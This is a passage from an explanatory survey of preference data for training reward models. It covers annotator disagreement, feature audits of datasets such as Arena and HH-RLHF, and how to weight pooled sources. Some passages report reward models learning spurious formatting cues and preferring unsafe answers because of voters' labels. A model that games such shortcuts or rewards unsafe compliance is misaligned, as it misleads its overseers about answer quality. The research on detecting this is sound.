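Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the ratings and on the choices, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One method weights the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the choice:

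$$\text{loss} = -m \ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Another method requires the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by m. The table gives accuracy on *RewardBench*.

| Training data and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
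| Choices, with strength as a required lead | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |
| Verdict in words, without reasons | 90.0 |

The standard error on a test of this size is about half a point, so ratings and weighted choices did equally well. Using both may have helped slightly. These scores come from the original *RewardBench*, which did not predict chatbot quality in Frick and colleagues' experiment. On this evidence, recording how strong each preference is matters more than whether annotators rate responses or choose between them. NVIDIA kept the comparison format for HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), which has more than 40,000 pairs and extends to coding and other languages.

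Bai and colleagues used preference strength only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. On PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models fitted strong preferences much more closely than weak ones when the pairs were in the training data, but predicted them hardly any better when the pairs were not.

The written reasons did not improve accuracy, but they can help a developer check the labels. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices, and auditors read the explanations as a quality check. PRISM's participants commented only on each conversation as a whole, which makes their comments harder to connect to a particular preference. The reasons annotators give can also depend on when they are asked. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in an opening survey correlated only weakly with the ones they later credited for their choices.

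### When annotators disagree

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors who labelled training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose labels were not used for training agreed 77.3% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of contractors preferred one answer and 16% the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where random choices would give 50%.

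Wang and colleagues measure agreement in HelpSteer2 with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the raw choices scored 0.49. For each pair, the researchers then kept the three most similar choices, dropped the pair if those were still far apart, and otherwise averaged them. For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is dropped. A pair with choices of −1, −1 and 1 is also dropped, because they average to about zero.

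After this filtering, kappa rose to 0.88. Much of the rise is automatic, because the procedure removes disagreement before measuring agreement. The labels may be cleaner, but a reward model trained on them gets few examples of questions on which people differ. Majority voting loses similar information, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. Averaging ratings does too, since two 1s and two 5s have the same mean as four 3s.

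Whether this information is worth keeping depends on why people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. They counted a pair as contested when annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this measure, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref were contested.

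The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and labelled the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Length contributed to 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were other common causes. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. So most disagreement came from differences in taste or interpretation, although the samples were small and the researchers had to infer the reasons.

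Standard reward models handle such pairs badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the scores differed by 1.34, closer to a clear win than a tie.

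Training on every individual label made the Bradley-Terry model less certain about every kind of pair. It should in principle have helped, because a 70:30 split trains the model to keep the lead between the two answers small. On MultiPref, the model's average probability for the chosen answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with a clear winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that annotators agreed were ties. The model still couldn't pick out contested pairs, scoring 0.44 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

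Since a single score can't separate indifference from division, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict both a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. They flagged pairs as likely to be contested when this quantity was low:

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

The constant λ was tuned on separate data. Similar means or widely spread opinions lower the result. Detection on MultiPref improved to 0.62, and the model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard model (66%). Detection at this level is useful for selecting pairs to review, but too unreliable for discarding them automatically.

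AI judges have the same problem. With a widely used prompt, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs with a clear winner. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse, the judge favoured the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A chatbot that consistently refused such requests would lose points.

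Earlier research on disagreement often relied on simulated annotators. Community Alignment has since provided 2,582 prompts with at least 10 annotators each, enough to estimate how opinion splits on each prompt. For most training pairs, a developer still has to choose between asking three people about one pair and asking one person about each of three pairs, which covers more prompts. A sensible compromise is to collect one label per pair for most of the data and many labels per pair for a random subset, to measure disagreement.

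### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators can agree on a wrong label when they overlook the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and another check them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, and statements that contradicted the source material in the prompt, lowered it much less.

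In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. The researchers admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and the correlation could arise partly because better answers sound more assertive. But the crowdworkers erred in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels from similar people wouldn't remove the errors. For factual questions, developers need annotators with the time and knowledge to check answers, or prompts with known answers.

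### Whose opinions come through

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the opinions of different social groups. One source of these opinions was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the percentage of each group that chose each answer. On a yes-or-no question, a reward model at 60% yes and a group at 80% yes would have an alignment of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

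The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. Alignment with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.73 for the reward model Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B. The ranking of groups by alignment was much more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and the models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the reward models to adopt a particular group's views did not overcome these tendencies.

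The consistent ranking may partly reflect how much the members of each group disagree among themselves. A reward model that scored both answers equally would have an alignment of 0.9 with a group split 60:40, so a model that scores answers nearly equally can appear closer to a divided group than to one whose members mostly agree. The source of any real leaning is also unclear. The seven models were trained on different preference data, including UltraFeedback's AI labels, so their similar rankings could come from the general text their base models had in common. Researchers would have to take the same measurements before and after preference training to separate these influences.

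An annotator's preferences may also vary over a working day. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress or distress could change which answers people reward. Their paper is a proposal with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and they have no data showing that this happens. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who review harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

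The mathematics of the argument is sound. Suppose rested annotators are evenly divided between a comforting answer and a blunt one, while 70% of strained annotators choose the comforting one. If strained annotators supply 40% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 58% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.32 higher than the blunt one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. The effect would cancel out only if some annotators shifted one way and others the opposite way.

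This is difficult to test on existing datasets because they rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator saw earlier. A developer collecting new data could record these, along with anonymous annotator IDs and timestamps. They could then give each annotator the same few pairs early and late in a shift to see whether their choices change.

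## Finding out what a dataset teaches before training on it

A developer can read a few hundred preference pairs, but a large dataset has hundreds of thousands, and two long answers usually differ in many ways at once. Training a reward model doesn't explain much either, because it gives scores without reasons. Movva and colleagues designed an audit that lists, in plain words, how the paired answers in a dataset differ and which differences are associated with being chosen. They ran it on seven datasets, including Arena's votes, Reddit pairs from SHP-2, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so the results mostly concern taste and judgment.

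The audit distinguishes measurable preferences, which are features on which the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which answer people chose. In about 14% of the pairs in Community Alignment, one answer recommends cheap, minimalist options more than the other does. Annotators chose that answer no more often than the other, so a preference for thrift is measurable in this dataset but not expressed. In 13% of the pairs, the answers differ in how much they stress sustainability, and annotators clearly favoured the answer that stressed it less.

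The preferences a dataset can measure depend only on the answers it contains, so a developer can list them before paying for any labels. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers within each dataset vary in different ways. In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages at all. On abortion, for example, one answer gives information while the other declines. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies, for instance between practical steps and advice about mindset.

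### From two answers to a list of features

The audit starts with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Movva and colleagues used one from OpenAI that returns 1,536 numbers. They embedded both answers and subtracted one list from the other, which removes much of what the answers have in common. They left out the prompt because including it did not consistently improve predictions of the label.

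The individual numbers in the difference mean nothing to a reader. The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that summarises its input in a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$z = \text{keep largest}\left(W(e_A - e_B)\right), \qquad e_A - e_B \approx D\,z$$

Here e is an answer's embedding, W and D are tables of weights that the network learns, and z has 32 entries, one for each feature. The network sets all but the largest entries to zero, leaving about four per pair on average. Because it has to rebuild every difference from so few entries, each feature comes to represent a contrast that recurs in many pairs. An entry's sign shows which answer has more of the feature. If answer A refuses and answer B complies with a neat bulleted list, the refusal feature might be +3 and the list feature −2, with nearly all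 the others at zero. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset and found that using more than 32 features mostly produced duplicates.

The researchers then used GPT-5 to name the features. They gave it five pairs with high values of a feature, asked what distinguished the answers, and repeated this with other pairs until they had five candidate names. To check each name, they had GPT-5 mini read 300 other pairs and decide which answer in each fitted the name better, or whether neither did. They kept the name for which GPT-5 mini's choices correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation could have been due to chance. Of the 32 features, 31 passed this check in Community Alignment, 22 in Arena and 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF.

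Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature separately, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

In this formula, z is the value of that one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are learned in training. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a named feature and length in place of the reward model's scores. The formula includes length because features such as headings and lists tend to come with longer answers, and without ℓ their estimated effect would include any general preference for length.

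To make β easier to read, the researchers converted it into a change in win rate. This is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature minus the chance that A wins when B has more of it, with the difference in length held fixed. A change of −31 points means that, of two equally long answers, the one with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

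### What people rewarded in each dataset

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the feature.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
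| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

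Refusing hurts an answer's chances in Arena more than any other feature the audit found. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of this feature, they found mostly toxic requests that one chatbot had refused and the other had fulfilled, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Other refusals deserve to lose, because the request was harmless. The preference for sexual content stayed the same after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of voters disliking refusals.

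HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference on violent and illegal requests, but they also disfavoured responses that expressed uncertainty in general. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise hedging even when it is appropriate. Movva and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the wording of the features above differs across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose a dozen general features and had GPT-5 mini look for each of them in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Jokes and informality made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Arena's voters also liked an informal tone, while in PRISM it was the feature annotators disliked most. A critical stance that stresses negative consequences helped an answer on Reddit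 and hurt it in Community Alignment. The datasets agreed on little beyond direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, so a developer should know about these conflicts before pooling the datasets.

The result for sustainability shows why someone still has to read examples. Community Alignment's annotators probably rejected answers that brought up sustainability because those answers didn't address the request, rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. Most of the annotators (75%) describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, somebody asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer suggests renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. In another, a beginner wants to build a website and gets advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Politics may still have played a part, since the size of the effect varied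 with the annotators' political views and country. A reward model trained on these pairs could give lower scores to sustainability advice even when a user has asked for it.

An average preference can also hide a minority who disagree with it. In Community Alignment, the strongest preference is for lists over prose, but it also varies more between annotators than any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

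### How much of the choice the features explain

A list of plausible features could still leave out most of what drives people's choices. To check this, Movva and colleagues predicted the labels from the features alone and compared the result with a reward model they had built by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives answer A better odds in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

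The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. The last column below shows the features' gain over guessing as a percentage of the reward model's gain. This percentage averages 67%.

| Dataset | Named features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
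| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The audit is therefore much more informative about Arena than about HH-RLHF. In HH-RLHF, about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing was already lost with the full embeddings, before the autoencoder reduced them to 32 features, so a better list of feature names would not recover it. The 93% for Arena also needs careful interpretation. It means the features capture nearly everything Arena's reward model learned from the votes, but that model had the lowest AUC of the five and did not learn all that the voters cared about.

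Community Alignment's annotators also wrote explanations of their choices, which the audit never used, so they allow another check. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features that were active in the pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features that were not active. A match only required the same topic, so an annotator who praised a list and one who complained about it both counted. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features from five datasets, and considered all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

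### Correcting the labels

Developers can also use a feature that has flagged a problem to find the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues ranked Arena's pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Accuracy on the safety questions of *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. Changes in accuracy on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

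The base model, prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the swapped labels account for the 37-point gain. This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's judgments come from its preference labels. A reward model that had learned nothing about safety would score around 25% by guessing, so one that scores 8.9% has learned to prefer the unsafe answer. Changing this took few labels compared with the roughly 240,000 pairs in the two Arena releases before filtering.

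The corrected model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers tested the correction on only one small model. Swapping labels also replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's. In one of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the prompt asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate her companions. One chatbot wrote it, the other declined, and the voter chose the interview. Movva and colleagues present this vote as an unsafe preference, but many people would call the interview dark comedy. Swapping labels by feature value alone will reverse some votes like this one, so developers should read a sample of the pairs first.

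The swaps also changed Arena's Elo ratings of chatbots. A 50-point lead in Elo corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons. When the researchers recomputed the ratings with 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. More recent, higher-rated chatbots tended to lose points, which suggests that they refuse less often.

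### Other ways to describe a dataset

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), compares answers without embeddings by asking a language model to explain each choice. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for the principles. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar rules and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the rule as irrelevant. The researchers drop rules that apply to under 10% of pairs and rank the rest by correct votes minus wrong ones. Without this testing, judges given the rules did no better than guessing on labels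 that contradicted the model's own preferences.

Findeis and colleagues tested constitutions by giving them to a judge and counting how many of the original labels the judge reproduced. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four human annotators each, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. High agreement proves little here, because GPT-4o's training had already given it much the same preferences as the annotators. So the researchers reversed every label and repeated the test. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With one drawn from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. Reversing the labels is a useful control for anyone who explains preference data with a language model, since it separates what the model found in the data from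 the preferences it already had.

In a larger search for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested selected rules on about 13,000 choices. A rule that favours neutrality over information picked the winner in 58% of the PRISM pairs and 41% of the Arena pairs it applied to. This agrees with Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM's annotators liked a neutral tone. A rule that favours "overly lengthy" answers applied to 97% of PRISM pairs and was right in 58% of them. PRISM's answers had a 50-word limit, so the model applying the rule probably chose the longer answer, whether or not it was too long.

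Movva and colleagues compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. After controlling for length and the same method's other features, 43 of their 50 features reliably predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Their method also detected the votes for unsafe answers in Arena, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had eight reliable features, but when the researchers put both sets into the same regression, all eight from Inverse Constitutional AI remained reliable, compared with four of their own.

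Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to reduce preferences to a short general list in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Arena votes, merged the 4,469 different phrases it produced into 230 categories, and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity came up in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. The 21 categories cover over 89% of the phrases, but that figure measures how well they sort GPT-4o's vocabulary, not how well they predict a vote.

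As a check, 50 people each looked at 20 tasks built from Arena pairs and marked the reasons that might explain why the winning answer had won. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" only about 8% of the time. But they were explaining strangers' votes and already knew the outcome, and it is easy to call a winning answer clear. A developer also would not learn about Arena's votes against refusals from any of the seven most common categories. The categories are more useful for comparing chatbots. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked chatbots using only votes that GPT-4o had attributed to conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the overall leader, came third.

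Both of these methods infer reasons from choices people have already made. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the inferences as they choose. A language model first reads unlabeled pairs of options and suggests reasons for choosing each option. The researchers condense these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and fit a direction in the embedding space to each one. As a participant makes choices, the program shows what each choice seems to imply, for example that the person likes emotional depth in films, and the participant can confirm, delete or change it.

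They tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Limiting the preference model to the named dimensions made it 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films than limiting it to the same number of random directions. Letting people confirm or delete inferences added another 4.5 points on dilemmas, but accuracy on films fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The film participants still preferred the summaries of their taste that included their corrections. People can evidently endorse a description of their preferences that predicts their choices no better than the one it replaced, so agreement from annotators isn't enough to validate an audit.

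Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run the experiment on chatbot answers, where the method looks weaker. Their 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness, structure and depth, captured 6% of the variation between embeddings, compared with 15–17% in the other domains. Some of the uncaptured variation may not affect anyone's choice, but a short list of obvious qualities still seems to leave out a lot.

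### What a written list can miss

All of these methods find correlations. Arena's voters may like headings and bold type, or they may like the answers of stronger chatbots that happen to use them. Findeis and colleagues add that several different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. A developer could test whether voters like the formatting itself by changing only the formatting of existing answers and collecting new choices. The voters' reasons matter less for predicting what a reward model might learn, because training favors any feature that helps predict the label.

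The feature names are also only approximate. In the Reddit data, Movva and colleagues found that "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features must respond to different things, but it isn't clear from the names what those are. They advise treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values for the feature.

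A more basic difficulty is that people may recognise a good answer without being able to describe what makes it good. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference escapes description. They collected 2.8 million texts with judgments that people had made for their own reasons, including forum votes, paper acceptances and literary prizes, and set up 42 prediction tasks. For each task they compared three kinds of model. One used only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added written criteria that a language model applied to the text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and labels, with the scores from the checks and criteria available to it. The share of the preference that the checks and written criteria capture is

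$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{trained}} - 0.5}$$

which is the same ratio as the 67% in Movva and colleagues' study. For upvotes on short stories in the subreddit WritingPrompts, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, which gives 0.165/0.292, or 57%. For upvotes on jokes, the share was about 85%. Across the tasks, community votes were the hardest kind of judgment to put into words and selections by editors and juries the easiest. That is a warning for anyone who audits vote data with written criteria alone.

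On the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. Adding more would probably help little, since a statistical estimate of the criteria still undiscovered put the ceiling at 0.668. Across tasks, Spangher and colleagues estimate that perfecting the prompts would add at most 0.05 and using an ideal judge at most 0.031. The trained model could also have exploited irrelevant clues, such as traces of when somebody posted a story. After the researchers removed the clues they could find, the part beyond the written criteria was still 34–43% for the short stories.

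The other explanations they tested don't account for this remainder, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. Undetected shortcuts could still make up some of it. Two annotators read texts that the trained model rated much higher than the criteria did, and often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. The annotators could name these qualities but had trouble specifying them in enough detail for a model to detect.

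Whether a preference is articulable also depends on the judge reading the criteria. One of the best criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability". This is of little use to a judge that hasn't already learned what people like to share, so much of the criterion's predictive power comes from the judge's general language training. The same applies whenever an audit relies on a language model to recognise "clarity" or "relevance".

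When the trained model and the criteria picked different texts from the same group, people's choices matched the trained model's more often, by 4.4 to 1 for citations of academic papers and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers on a mathematics forum. A developer auditing preference pairs can use such disagreements by training a small reward model on the data, then reading the pairs where it is confident and correct but the named features predict the wrong answer or no clear winner. Those pairs are the best place to look for a quality or shortcut missing from the list of features.

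## Selecting, cleaning and weighting the sources

Developers usually train a reward model on several datasets at once. By default, every preference pair counts equally, so a source's influence depends on how many pairs it contributes. One widely used public mixture comes from RLHFlow, an open-source project for training reward models and chatbots. It contains 796,391 pairs from eight sources (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*).

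| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 42.7% | GPT-4's ratings |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20.3% | Whether a solution to a reasoning problem is correct |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 115,396 | 14.5% | Crowdworkers' choices |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.7% | Reddit votes |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.7% | Annotators' ratings |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.4% | Annotators' choices |
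| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | 1.9% | GPT-4's ratings |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | 0.9% | GPT-4's ratings |

People labelled only 272,702 of these pairs, or 34%. Reddit voters labelled about a third of those, and recruited annotators labelled the rest. UltraFeedback alone is larger than all four human-labelled sources combined, so a reward model trained on this mixture learns more from GPT-4's preferences than from those of any group of people. The mixture also leaves out the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and the only source built for safety, PKU-SafeRLHF, makes up 3.4% of the mixture.

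These shares depend on how many pairs each prompt contributes. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of roughly 64,000 prompts, and four answers can form six pairs. RLHFlow includes 340,025 of these pairs, or more than five per prompt. If it included only one pair per UltraFeedback prompt and everything else stayed the same, UltraFeedback's share would fall to 12%, and people would have labelled just over half of the mixture. The extra pairs add new comparisons but reuse the same prompts and answers.

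Many public datasets are themselves mixtures, so a developer who adds both a mixture and one of the datasets it contains counts the shared pairs twice. It is best to remove duplicates across all the sources before calculating each source's share of the data.

### What pooling does when sources conflict

In the audit described earlier, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate on Arena by 31 points. Suppose a developer combines Arena's votes with a more cautious source in which refusing raises the win rate by 14 points. Refusals then win 34.5% of the time on Arena and 57% in the cautious source.

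If a fraction s of the pairs that involve a refusal come from Arena, the refusal's overall win rate is 0.345s + 0.57(1−s). The pooled data is neutral when

$$0.345\,s + 0.57\,(1-s) = 0.5$$

which gives s = 0.31. Once Arena supplies more than 31% of these pairs, the pooled data penalises refusals. With an even split, refusals win 45.75% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model puts them 0.17 behind. Trained separately, it would put them 0.64 behind on Arena and 0.28 ahead on the cautious source.

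Refusals may also be more common in one source than in the other. If they distinguish the answers in 16% of Arena's pairs but only 9% of the cautious source's, the mixture weight w at which the two preferences cancel out satisfies

$$31 \times 0.16\,w = 14 \times 0.09\,(1-w)$$

so w is about 0.20. In a mixture of 100,000 pairs, 20,000 pairs from Arena would include 3,200 with a refusal, and the other 80,000 would include 7,200. Arena would thus supply a fifth of the mixture but nearly a third of the pairs that bear on refusals, enough to cancel the preference of the other four fifths.

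This is an illustration, not a forecast for real datasets. The 14 points come from HH-RLHF annotators' dislike of answers that engage with violent or illegal requests, which isn't quite the opposite of Arena voters' dislike of refusals.

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it doesn't have to average the sources if it can distinguish them by their prompts. It could learn to penalise refusals after prompts that look like Arena's and reward them after prompts that look like the cautious source's. The mixture weight would then matter little for a new prompt that clearly resembled one source. But the resemblance might come from something irrelevant, such as conversation length or punctuation, so two users with the same dangerous request could get different treatment.

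To check whether a reward model could tell its data sources apart by their prompts, a developer can train a small classifier to guess each preference pair's source from the prompt alone. If the classifier does no better than chance, the reward model can't separate the sources by prompt either. If the classifier is nearly always right, the reward model could separate them, though it may not.

Some evidence suggests that conflicting preferences can lead to a worse outcome than averaging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Skywork AI, mentions early experiments in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues, such as text format. This makes sense if the format happens to differ between the conflicting pairs, because any feature that separates them helps reduce the loss. However, the study gives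 no figures and describes the finding as under-studied.

### Training on one source at a time

The most direct way to learn what a source contributes is to train a reward model on it alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did this for each of 39 public datasets, some of which are mixtures, and also trained a model on all of them combined. The table shows some of their results. The average covers seven tests: the three shown, the original *RewardBench*, the part of PPE with checkable answers, RMB and JudgeBench.

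| Training data | Arena votes in PPE | *RewardBench 2* | *RM-Bench* | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 63.1 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| UltraInteract | 60.0 | 47.4 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
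| Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 41.9 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 44.8 |

The reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes predicted other Arena votes better than the other 39 reward models did. On *RM-Bench*, which tests for correctness, it scored 13 points lower than the model trained on UltraFeedback. A second, smaller set of Arena votes showed the same pattern. Whether Arena is a good source therefore depends on whether the developer wants to predict which answers visitors will like or which are correct.

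A model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF disagreed with Arena's voters 58% of the time. The conflict over refusals may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the model did badly on nearly every test. A model trained only on dangerous requests may also learn little about what makes an ordinary answer good.

The model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9, half a point below the best single-dataset model, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the combined model led on none of the seven tests, and on Arena votes it scored 3.9 points below the model trained on Arena alone, because the other sources diluted what it learned about Arena voters' preferences.

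A small source can have a large effect. Two of the datasets come from RLHFlow and, judging by their names, contain about 80,000 pairs with safety data and 78,000 without it. The model trained on the version with safety data scored 5.7 points higher on *RewardBench* and 9.1 points higher on *RM-Bench*, both of which include safety questions. If the names are accurate, about 2% of the pairs account for most of the difference. Those pairs probably covered a distinction that was rare in the rest of the data, and a source's share of the mixture doesn't show whether it does this.

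Testing each source alone is a limited guide to mixing them. The datasets here differ in size, prompts, answers and labels, so the scores don't show which of these features to copy. They also can't show what a source adds when the others are already in the mix.

### Cleaning labels with people and models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded that improving the labels in public preference data mattered more than adding pairs. They gathered 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written at least some of the text in more than 99% of the 40 million pairs.

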